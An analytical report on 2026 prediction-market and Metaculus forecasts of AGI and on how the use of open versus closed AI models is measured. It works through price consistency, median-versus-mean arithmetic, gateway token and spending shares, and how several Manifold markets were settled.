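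The yearly odds from this set look unreliable. The June prices give 7 points to 2029 and 2 points to 2030. Ten weeks earlier, on 28 March, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) listed the same three deadlines at 56, 57 and 62 per cent, which gives 1 point to 2029 and 5 to 2030. Imprecise prices probably explain this reversal, since it is hard to think of any news that would cause it. Each yearly figure is the difference between two prices, so if each price can be 3 cents out, the difference can be 6 cents out, and most of these yearly figures are no bigger than that. The cumulative prices are more reliable. All three rose by 8 to 14 points between March and June.

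### A later deadline cannot be less likely

Anything that happens before April 2028 also happens before January 2031, so the contract with the later deadline should never be cheaper than the one with the earlier deadline. This holds regardless of anyone's views on AI, and readers can use it to check a set of prices without knowing the subject.

One listing of Kalshi's any-company contracts in June 2026 showed 61 cents for April 2028 and 46 cents for January 2031, though the contract with the later deadline should cost at least as much. If both prices were live, a trader could buy Yes on the 2031 contract for 46 cents and No on the 2028 contract for 39, paying 85 cents for the pair.

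| First announcement by any company | Yes on January 2031 pays | No on April 2028 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | $1 | Nothing | $1 |
| April 2028 to December 2030 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later, or never | Nothing | $1 | $1 |

She gets back at least a dollar in every case, so she makes at least 15 cents before fees, whatever she thinks about AGI. One of the two contracts pays by April 2028, which makes the return about 9 per cent a year. If nobody has announced AGI by then, she still holds the 2031 contract.

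The certain profit was very probably not available. A listing gives one number for each contract, and that number can be the last trade, however old. To make the trade, she would need one person willing to sell the 2031 contract at 46 cents and, at the same moment, another willing to buy the 2028 one at 61 cents. Another copy of the prices from the same day had the 2031 contract at about 70 cents, close to the 73 per cent on Solflare, so the 46 cents looks like an old price. At 70 cents, the pair costs $1.09 and no longer guarantees a profit.

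PredictMarketCap had a milder case in March, with April 2028 at 51 per cent and July 2028 at 48. Buying Yes on July and No on April would cost 97 cents, and an ordinary spread would cancel the 3-cent profit. Such small violations can last a long time because so little money is at stake.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the prices are accurate, since a set at 1, 2 and 3 per cent passes, and so does one at 90, 95 and 99 per cent. A failure shows that at least one of the prices is wrong or out of date, but a reader who has seen only one of them can't tell whether that one is at fault.

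A forecasting platform has no trades to enforce even this much consistency. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, and the median wait from there to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median for the first general system, 8 November 2030. Several things could partly explain this. Medians do not strictly add up, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question against about 1,900 for the general one, and the general system has to assemble a model car, which a superintelligence without a robot might not be able to do. Still, a trader could bet against a pattern like this in market prices, while a Metaculus forecaster can only submit another forecast.

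### What the four venues showed in 2026

Two Manifold questions are useful comparisons. *Will we get AGI before 2027?* resolves to yes if somebody creates a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems "much like a human being" and announces it by the deadline. *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question of the same name, including its resolution criteria. The table gives the most recent figure for each question.

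| Venue and question | Date | Forecast | What has to happen | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | 8 June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | A company officially announces AGI | Not shown |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | 3 April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | OpenAI announces AGI | Not shown |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | June 2026 | About 12% before 2027 | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | Not shown |
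| Manifold, AGI before 2027 | 9 May 2026 | 3% | Somebody creates AGI and announces it | 309 |
| Manifold, copy of the general question | 18 April 2026 | Mean of 2036.4 | One system passes four tests, including the model car | 23 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | 26 October 2026 | Median of 3 September 2027 | One system passes four easier tests | About 1,800 |
| Metaculus, general | 26 October 2026 | Median of 8 November 2030 | One system passes four tests, including the model car | About 1,900 |

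The closest thing to a count of Polymarket's traders is Struct's figure of 1,000 for the previous year's contract, which had the same wording.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 run from 3 per cent on Manifold to 15 per cent on Kalshi. Differences in the markets' wording probably explain most of the gap, since Kalshi and Polymarket would pay out on a premature claim of AGI from OpenAI, while Manifold should not. If so, roughly 10 of Kalshi's 15 points reflect the chance of such a claim. This estimate is rough because the figures are about a month apart and Manifold's traders stake play money.

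Wording can't explain the gap between Manifold's 2036.4 and Metaculus, because the two questions have identical criteria. Longterm Wiki recorded the Metaculus median for a general system as April 2033 in late February 2026, and in June it was February 2033, so Manifold's number was about three years later at the time. A large part of this is that Manifold reports the mean, or expected year, and Metaculus the median. Suppose traders give a 60 per cent chance to 2030, 30 per cent to 2038 and 10 per cent to 2070. The median is 2030, but the mean is

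0.6 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2038 + 0.1 × 2070 = 2036.4.

A small chance of a very late date makes the mean much later but leaves the median unchanged. In a market with 23 traders, two or three who persistently bet on a late date could have the same effect.

The same confusion may lie behind a figure in The Information, which wrote in late 2025 that Manifold's traders thought it "a coin flip" whether AGI would come before or after 2036. If the number on the site was an expected year, the date with even odds was earlier. The article also reported prices of 11 to 15 per cent on Kalshi and Polymarket for OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026. Those prices were about the same in April and June. Since half the year had gone by June, either the implied yearly rate had roughly doubled or traders had not updated the price.

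Two venues can seem to agree when their questions are about different things. In June, Kalshi's any-company contracts implied a median before 2029, and Metaculus's median for a weakly general system was 23 June 2028. Quoting both as evidence for "AGI around 2028" would be a mistake, because the first is about what companies will say and the second depends on tests such as an Atari game. The dates of the figures also matter, because Kalshi's and Polymarket's are from before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the Metaculus figures in the table are from after it.

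Over a longer period, the forecast dates have moved less than one might expect. In January 2024, AI Impacts found that predictions for human-level AI ranged from 2031 to 2038 across the markets and platforms it knew of. Almost three years later, the Metaculus date for a general system is only slightly earlier than that range, though models have improved enormously.

### Why the Metaculus date moved later while models improved

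| Date of forecast | Median, weakly general | Median, general |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for a weakly general system moved 16 months later. The arithmetic suggests that forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI.

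In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a quarter of its probability on dates before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. By late July 2026 no system had counted. A forecaster who had learned nothing else in the meantime would delete the probability on the dates that had gone by and scale up the rest:

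- If the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 36 of the 100 points were on dates up to 26 July 2026.
- That leaves 64 points, and half of them is 32.
- The new median is therefore the date at which the old distribution reached 36 + 32 = 68 points, which is July 2029.

A smoother curve, with more of the probability in the earlier years, gives a median around the beginning of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, earlier than either estimate. So forecasters had raised their odds for the years ahead, but the median still moved later because AGI had not arrived by the early dates.

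Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) fits this explanation. In August 2025 its lower quartile was 28 November 2027, so a much smaller share of its probability was on dates that had passed by the next summer, and its median moved by only three months.

The date had slipped before. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker system, and when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. Both dates passed without a qualifying system.

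The criteria are a second reason. A system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the milestones. Further gains on those milestones bring the question no closer to resolving, and laboratories have little reason to attempt the Atari game. One bettor on that Manifold market staked 500 units of play money on No, citing the Atari game and the rule that a single unified system must pass every test.

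The trend then reversed in the three months to 26 October, when the weakly general median moved almost a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. Astra launched in that period and is the obvious explanation, especially since its ARC-AGI-3 scores are more relevant to the Atari test than an exam score would be. Two snapshots three months apart aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show which week the forecasts moved and much else happened in AI that autumn.

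In the October figures, the lower quartile for a weakly general system was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates more than a month in the past. Some of that may come from people who entered a forecast long ago and never updated it. Other forecasters may think that Astra or an earlier model already qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the event. The published median is probably somewhat earlier than it would be if every forecaster had removed the dates that had already passed.

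### Odds that somebody has copied wrongly

Few people look up these numbers on the venues themselves, and the pages that repeat them are often wrong. The worst example is a page headed "Will AGI be achieved by 2026?", which gave a probability of 49 per cent but listed contracts underneath on the popular vote in elections to the US House of Representatives. A program had presumably matched the wrong market to the title, and anyone who quoted the page without scrolling down would have reported the odds of an election result as the odds of AGI.

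A reader of PredictMarketCap's page could easily make a milder version of the same error. The page's title refers to an announcement before 1 July 2026, but the first figure under it, 62 per cent, is the price for 2031. None of the five prices listed is for the deadline in the title.

Other errors come from misstating the event that a contract covers. Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026), a syndicated article from February, says that Kalshi's traders put a 42 per cent probability on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030. The number is plausible, since the same contract stood at 44 per cent in April, but the contract pays when OpenAI *announces* AGI.

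The newsletter article *AGI Timelines*, from 19 February 2026, gave the Metaculus median for a general system as 2031, but a copy of the question from a week later showed April 2033. The article also put the lower quartile at 2027 and took this to mean that one forecaster in four expected AGI within eighteen months. The lower quartile is the date by which the pooled probability of AGI reaches 25%, so it could be 2027 even if no forecaster thought AGI by then was more likely than not.

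The venues' own pages are also easy to misread. An October 2025 copy of Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* has "2035" at the top, where Manifold normally puts the date a market closes. The copy contains no forecast, though a reader could mistake "2035" for one.

Archived pages can show forecasts older than their archive dates, and this is usually hard to notice. One page archived in November 2025 gives the Metaculus median for a weakly general system as 12 November 2027, which fits between the August 2025 and June 2026 figures. But that forecast is almost certainly older than the archive date, because the page counts 1,516 forecasters when the question already had 1,674 in August, and the number normally only rises.

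## How use of open and closed models is measured

"Use" of a model can refer to several quantities, and in late 2026 open models were ahead of closed ones on some and behind on others. Whether open models have overtaken closed ones therefore depends on which quantity is measured, though the question looks easier to answer than whether AGI has arrived, because there are records of use.

| Measure | What it counts | Were open models ahead in late 2026? |
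|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Pieces of text that models read and write | Yes on two public services, unknown overall |
| Spending | What customers pay to use models | No, on the figures available |
| Downloads | Copies of a model's files taken from a public site | No comparison possible, since nobody can download a closed model |
| Users | Firms or developers that use a model at all | Probably not |
| Leaderboard rank | Quality in tests or users' votes, not use | Not quite |

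A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually pay for models by the token. The best public counts come from gateways, services that connect developers to many models through one account. A headline about the use of open models could refer to their share of tokens, their share of spending, or the share of customers who run an open model, and these can differ widely even on one gateway in one month. For June 2026, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put open models at 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens and under 4 per cent of spending. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model that month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

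### Token shares

OpenRouter is the most cited gateway. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They saw which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens went in and out, but not the text.

Open models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0 per cent of weekly volume and other open models 13.7 per cent, although Chinese models came close to 30 per cent in some weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues thought the open share had reached an equilibrium of roughly 30 per cent, but it had more than doubled by the following summer.

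Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* uses OpenRouter's public data to show that monthly volume grew from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. Chinese models took a lasting lead over American ones around 19 March 2026 and had nearly two-thirds of use in July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10 per cent of traffic, so free access doesn't explain the rise. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the venture investor Tunguz put open models' mid-2026 share at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could class as open or closed.

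Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November, with 111.16 trillion for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones. The two national figures almost certainly cover only the nine most-used models, since together they fall about 80 trillion short of the total. The four largest Chinese models in the article add up to 102.8 trillion, which leaves about the right amount for the other two Chinese models in the top nine. It is therefore safe to say only that Chinese models had at least 53 per cent of the total. Their 85 per cent share of the two national figures combined almost certainly applies only to the top nine.

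Most open-model use on OpenRouter is almost certainly of Chinese models, because the two categories overlap heavily, though some Chinese models are closed. Much of that use is of a single product, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which handled 65 trillion tokens that week, or 31 per cent of the platform's total. A price rise or ban affecting DeepSeek alone could therefore move the open share by many points.

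Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) counts only four developers as open: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four are Chinese, so Vercel's open share excludes open models from non-Chinese developers such as Meta and Mistral.

Tokens also measure the length of the work rather than the number of people or jobs, so a model maker can gain token share without gaining customers. Vercel found that requests to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which developers use for long tasks, were about twelve times as long as requests to its predecessor, K2.5.

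### How much traffic a gateway sees

During an argument over how to settle Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?*, one trader wrote that OpenRouter had served 136.78 trillion tokens in 2025, while OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, averaged 8.6 trillion a day. By those figures, OpenRouter's total for the year equals about 16 days of usage at a single closed provider.

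a16z's *The State of AI* reports that OpenRouter has grown to more than 100 trillion tokens a year, which is plausible. The ten largest open-model developers in the study by Aubakirova and colleagues account for 33.8 trillion tokens. If open models averaged about 27 per cent of volume, the platform's total would be around 127 trillion.

The OpenAI number is less reliable because the trader gave no source for it. It equals 6 billion tokens a minute, which looks more like a round rate quoted at one moment than a yearly average. If OpenAI was growing quickly, a rate from late in the year would overstate the average. But even if the true average was half as high, OpenRouter would have processed only as many tokens in the year as OpenAI's API did in 32 days.

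The same trader put Google's usage at nearly 1,000 trillion tokens in June 2025 alone, about seven times OpenRouter's total for the year, and ByteDance's at 30 trillion a day that September. Company totals like these are hard to compare because a developer may count tokens from its own chatbot or search engine as well as those it sells to other firms.

MIT Sloan describes separate research that supports this. Nagle and Yue tracked OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and estimated that it accounted for about 1 per cent of global spending on running AI models.

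All these ratios are now out of date. OpenRouter handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day, so it takes less than five days to process as many tokens as it did in all of 2025. Its daily volume is about 3.5 times the figure the trader gave for OpenAI, but OpenAI has presumably grown too, and a fair comparison would need its total for the same week.

A small sample can still be a good one if its users are typical. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter representative because of its size and diversity, but OpenRouter itself and the investor a16z were among the organisations behind the study. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the platform attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because it is designed for switching between models. Journal du Net found that OpenAI had never ranked first on OpenRouter in any month, probably because most OpenAI customers go to the company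 directly.

A simple formula shows how little the gateway's share settles. Suppose the gateway handles a fraction *s* of all tokens, open models have a share *o* of its traffic, and they have a share *e* of traffic everywhere else. The overall open share is

*s* × *o* + (1 − *s*) × *e*.

If *s* is 5 per cent and *o* is 70 per cent, the overall share is 13 per cent when *e* is 10 per cent and 41.5 per cent when *e* is 40 per cent. In either case, the rise in OpenRouter's open share from a third to 70 per cent would have added less than two percentage points to the overall share. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, but any small gateway would give much the same result.

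Public counts also err in the other direction, because anyone can run an open model on their own machines, and those tokens are not publicly counted. For example, a hospital might switch from OpenAI's API to an open model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building. The switch would reduce the closed total but add nothing to any published open total.

Hardware limits this hidden use for the largest models. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far more than a home computer can handle. Smaller open models can run on a laptop, where their use is just as hidden. Nobody has a good estimate of the amount of private use, so it isn't clear whether gateway data overstates or understates the open share of all use.

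### Why most of the tokens can be a minority of the spending

Vercel's gateway gives the clearest recent comparison. The figures up to July come from Vercel's own reports, those for August come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and those for September come from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

| 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
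|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

Open models' share of Vercel's tokens passed half in August, but closed models still accounted for 86 per cent of spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated from the August data that the average token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model.

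A much smaller price gap can have the same effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, which AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes as half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If nine tokens in ten are input, a million tokens cost $2.80 on Kimi and $5.60 on Opus. Suppose a firm sends 60 million tokens to Kimi and 40 million to Opus:

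| Model | Tokens | Cost | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 60 million | $168 | 60% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 40 million | $224 | 40% | 57% |

If open models have a share *t* of tokens and a closed token costs *k* times as much as an open one, the open share of spending is *t* / (*t* + *k*(1 − *t*)). At Vercel's August ratio of 7.8, open models would need 89 per cent of tokens to reach half of spending.

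The ratio depends on which models customers pick, and open models vary widely in price. Tunguz (2026) estimated in July that the median leading open model cost only about 15 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost roughly 90 per cent less. Almost all the growth in open models' share of Vercel's spending that month came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. So open models can gain revenue share by becoming more expensive, if customers think the better ones are worth the price.

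The gap between tokens and money already existed in the 2025 OpenRouter data, where closed models had about 80 per cent of tokens and 96 per cent of revenue. Those shares imply that closed models cost six times as much per token as open ones on average, the same figure that Nagle gives in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

Spending data also have gaps. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect discounts. A firm that runs an open model itself pays for chips and electricity, which surveys of model spending are unlikely to count as spending on open models.

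Few sources cover company spending beyond the gateways. Menlo Ventures surveyed more than 150 technical leaders in 2025 and concluded that companies were concentrating their spending on a few closed models, with Anthropic in the lead. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey predates the 2026 surge in Chinese models. Still, the result fits Vercel's later data, in which Anthropic alone took 64 per cent of spending in August.

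### Downloads and numbers of users

Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, displays a download count for each one. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported in the summer of 2026 that Kimi K3 ranked first with 968,000 downloads. It also cited a figure from the state news agency Xinhua of more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models to date.

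Download counts are a very poor measure of use, because one copy may serve millions of people or go unused, and automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly. Kimi K3 is as large as K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so very few of those 968,000 downloads can have resulted in someone running the full model. Downloads can help rank open models against each other, but they can't show whether open models have overtaken closed ones.

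Counting firms avoids some of these problems, because a heavy user counts the same as a light one. But the figure of one in eight covers only Vercel's enterprise customers in June, before the largest rise in open tokens. Many firms also use both kinds of model. If 80 per cent of firms used an open model and 95 per cent a closed one, closed models would be ahead on this measure even if most firms used open models for nearly all their work.

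### The gap in quality in late 2026

Leaderboards rank models by quality, which helps somewhat in predicting future use but doesn't measure current use. Two are especially common in forecasts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from a set of tests, and Arena ranks models by users' votes. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their head-to-head votes.

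In mid-2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index and the best open one, GLM-5.2, scored 51, according to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026). On Arena, Fable 5 scored 1507 and the leading open model scored 1471, ranking about 27th. A 36-point difference means users would prefer the leader's answer only about 55 per cent of the time, so the gap is much smaller than the rank suggests.

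FutureSearch also put the average lag since January at about four months, but a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, narrowed the gap between open and closed models. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. It probably ranked third, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had scored 58 and 56 in September, although AI Forecast Ledger placed it second. The best open model was then about 3 points behind the best closed one, compared with 9 in the summer. The index changed in September, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

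At launch, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own services, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they appeared on Hugging Face that day. K3.1 Pro was the "best open model" for twelve days before anyone outside Moonshot could download it.

Under K3.1 Pro's licence, a company that sells access to the model and makes more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the model's name. K3.1 Pro meets this report's definition of an open model, but some people reserve "open source" for software without such limits.

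An index score also hides how uneven K3.1 Pro is across tasks. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for Astra. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, it scored 39.4, against Astra's 65.8. It is also weak in cybersecurity, partly because Moonshot removed security data from its training to limit misuse.

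On Agent Arena, which draws on real users' sessions with AI agents, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall. This fits thezvi's argument in *On Kimi K3* that benchmarks made its predecessor, K3, look better than it was, and that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

The most-used models are often not the best ones. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5–11 October, while Claude Opus 5.5 processed 5 trillion. Yet the version of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek released later that month scored 42.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench in Moonshot's tests, 24 points below Opus.

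## Markets on open models overtaking closed ones

Most markets on open models overtaking closed ones define overtaking by quality rather than use. Quality is easier to measure because leaderboards publish scores, while nobody publishes a count of all the tokens that models process. The table lists ten questions that compare open and closed models. "Capability" means that an open model has to reach a named standard, and "rank" means a position or a gap on a leaderboard.

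| Question | Venue | Subject | Participants | Price or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will open-source AI win, through 2025? | Manifold | Use, output and prestige | 118 | Settled at its own price, 7% |
| The same, through 2028 | Manifold | Presumably the same | Not shown | 34% |
| Is LeCun right that open-source AI will be "unbeatable"? | Manifold | Rank or spending | 403 | No |
| Frontier open-source model on 1 January | Metaculus | Capability | 126 | 2024 No, 2025 Yes, 2026 annulled |
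| Open model as capable as GPT-4 before 2027 | Metaculus | Capability | 63 | Yes |
| Open model better than Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026 | Manifold | Capability | 14 | 86% |
| Open-source AI at least a year behind | Manifold | Capability | Not shown | 72% |
| Open model in Arena's top three in 2025 | Polymarket | Rank | 193 | Last trades at 99.9% |
| Open within 50 points of closed on coding, end of 2025 | Manifold | Rank | 8 | 29%; outcome unknown |
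| Open model top for a quarter of 2027 | FutureSearch | Rank | None (automated) | 13% |

Of the ten markets, only the two on whether open-source AI will "win" are directly about use, though the LeCun market touches on it through spending. All three use play money. Polymarket's contract is the only one of the ten that uses real money, about $48,000 by Struct's count. By comparison, another Polymarket contract, on whether a new Claude model would score at least 1540 on its Arena debut, drew $184,000.

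### "Will open-source AI win?"

The oldest of these markets dates from 2022 and has a rule only a few lines long. Open-source AI would win "in total output, real-world use, plus prestige", where prestige means that open laboratories attract the best talent. The author gave no weights for the three parts and planned to use comments, search trends and opinion on Twitter as evidence.

The author also planned to settle the market at a percentage instead of a plain Yes or No, and thought that 2022 would have settled at 70 to 80 per cent. On Manifold, a market that settles at 25 per cent pays 0.25 units of play money for each Yes contract and 0.75 for each No contract. The price in such a market is the traders' estimate of a number that somebody will choose later, rather than the probability of an event. A price of 25 per cent could therefore mean that all the traders expect a settlement at 25,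 or that a quarter of them expect a full Yes.

The title covers all of AI, which made the question even harder. One early trader could imagine open models winning in image generation but not in text. People could customise Stable Diffusion in ways that closed image products did not allow, which may be why the author rated 2022 so highly. Early in 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open model that reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, and another trader was surprised that the price had hardly moved.

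By January 2026 the market had 118 traders and a volume of 48,000 units, and somebody had to pick the number. One trader, apparently a moderator, had 20,000 units at stake and asked colleagues to decide. A second moderator suggested taking open models' 30 per cent share of tokens on OpenRouter and subtracting 5 points for their lower prestige, which gives 25 per cent. He asked traders for better data, and their replies on Manifold went in every direction:

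- A holder of No found the formula a little arbitrary but thought 25 per cent was about right, because open models had come so close to the best closed ones.
- Another trader cited the same OpenRouter study as proof that open models had already won on tokens, and wanted a Yes.
- A third objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve a very small fraction of their tokens through OpenRouter. With their own totals included, he joked, the formula would give about −2 per cent.

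The joke implies an open share of about 3 per cent. It also shows that the prestige adjustment is arbitrary, since there is no reason why lower prestige should subtract 5 points rather than 2 or 20.

The market first settled at 25 per cent. The moderator who had proposed the formula then accepted the objection and wrote that he would change the settlement to 5 per cent. He changed his mind again and used the market's own price. The market is listed as settled at 7 per cent on 23 January 2026.

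The objection to OpenRouter was sound, because a small gateway is a poor guide to total use. By the middle of 2026, Tunguz put the open share of OpenRouter's classifiable tokens at 69.1 per cent, so the same formula would have given 64 per cent within about six months, even though Tunguz adds that open models were still only a fraction of overall use. The successor market, which runs through 2028, stood at 34 per cent in a list of related questions on Manifold. If it uses the same rule, its traders are mostly forecasting which data a future moderator will trust.

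### What settling at the market price does

The choice of settlement mattered a good deal to the people holding contracts, and it also determines how accurate the market looks afterwards. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better.

| Settlement | Reasoning | 1,000 Yes contracts pay | 1,000 No contracts pay | Squared error of a 7% price |
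|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Open models already lead in tokens | 1,000 | 0 | 0.865 |
| 25% | OpenRouter share less 5 points | 250 | 750 | 0.032 |
| 7% | The market's own price | 70 | 930 | 0 |
| 5% | The moderator's second figure | 50 | 950 | 0.0004 |
| 0% | Open models did not win | 0 | 1,000 | 0.005 |

If the final price is *p* and the market settles at *p*, the squared error is (*p* − *p*)² = 0, whatever *p* is. A final price of 60 per cent would also have had zero error. Because the market settled at its own price, the settlement carries no information about open models, and estimates of Manifold's accuracy should exclude this market. Earlier prices do have errors above zero, but these only measure how well those prices predicted the final one.

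Settling this way also changes traders' incentives, if they expect it. Normally, a trader who buys at too high a price loses money when the market settles on the actual outcome. If the market will instead settle at its own price, she gains by moving that price in her favour just before the end.

The simplest kind of automated market maker, with a pool of 860 Yes contracts and 140 No contracts, prices Yes at 14 per cent. A trader who spends 100 units on Yes receives about 458 contracts and pushes the price to 32 per cent. If the market pays out at that price, her contracts are worth about 148 units. She gains 48 units from whoever funded the pool, without knowing anything about AI. Other traders could push the price back down by buying No, so the winner would be whoever traded last.

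Nobody in the thread seems to have tried this, and the moderator changed his or her mind too late for anyone to plan around it. The decision was also a fairly reasonable way to settle a hopeless question. Everyone received what their contracts were worth at the end, and nobody lost a large sum because of a formula that a moderator had made up in January. Cancelling the market and refunding the stakes would have left a cleaner record, but it would have taken profits away from people who had bought No years earlier, when Yes was priced higher.

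### The market on LeCun's claim

On 14 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* relied on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to judge the answer. It had 403 traders and a trading volume of 220,000 units, far more than any other play-money market on the subject with available figures.

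The market resolves Yes if it is "decisively clear" at the end of 2025 that open models are more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. The rule then narrows this to two tests, either of which is enough. Open models must fill all the leaderboards, with the successors to GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or most business spending on running models must go to ones built on open foundations. If the answer is unclear, the market resolves No.

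Traders argued for most of 2025 about the gap between "more cost-efficient" and those tests. One called R1 indisputably the best model for its combination of ability and cost, but conceded that it met neither test after another trader quoted them. Late in the year, another trader wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking matched or beat the best closed models for about a quarter of the cost, and called the market's price of about 1 per cent "kinda wild".

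He had a point about the wording, because spending is a poor test of cost-efficiency. The cheaper open models become, the larger the share of tokens they need to reach half of the spending. At a quarter of the price of closed models, they need 80 per cent of tokens. Nobody could have measured the spending properly either. One trader asked how to count the many Chinese products running on DeepSeek, and another tried to estimate the size of the whole market from a single estimate that OpenAI's revenue was $700 million.

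The market settled as No on 1 January 2026, which was surely right. Closed models still led on quality and had about 96 per cent of revenue in the 2025 OpenRouter data. The strict test was fair to LeCun's claim, because "unbeatable" is a very strong word. But a reader who saw only the title could easily have mistaken the price of 1 per cent for the chance that open models would be better value for money.

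Two choices by Yudkowsky made the market easy to settle. He declined to argue about licences, so models such as Meta's Llama counted as open source despite restrictions on commercial use. He also made the market default to No, so missing data on spending couldn't delay its resolution. However, that default pushes the price down whenever the evidence is likely to be unclear.

### Matching an old model and keeping up with new ones

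Some questions measure open models against a fixed target. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* gave open developers until 2027 to match GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. It resolved Yes, apparently by the end of 2024, with the community prediction at 99 per cent.

That 99 per cent forecast deserves little credit because the answer was already obvious by then. Metaculus also scores the community over the life of the question, and its score of 22 here suggests that forecasters leaned the right way but were far from certain. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100.

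Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* is a newer question of the same kind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and an open model has until the end of 2026 to beat it in at least one major benchmark category where Opus 4.5 was leading. The author lists Arena, Artificial Analysis and several specialised tests as possible sources but doesn't rank them, and admits that the settlement will depend on which ones take priority.

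Manifold's price for this market rose from 75 per cent, with six traders and 879 units of volume, to 86 per cent, with 14 traders and 2,200 units. The only comment comes from what appears to be a trading bot, which staked 30 units on Yes. Its first reason was that DeepSeek V3.2 already tied with Opus 4.5 on MMLU, but a tie wouldn't satisfy the rule. Its better reason was that an open model has to beat closed ones in only one category, which is a low bar.

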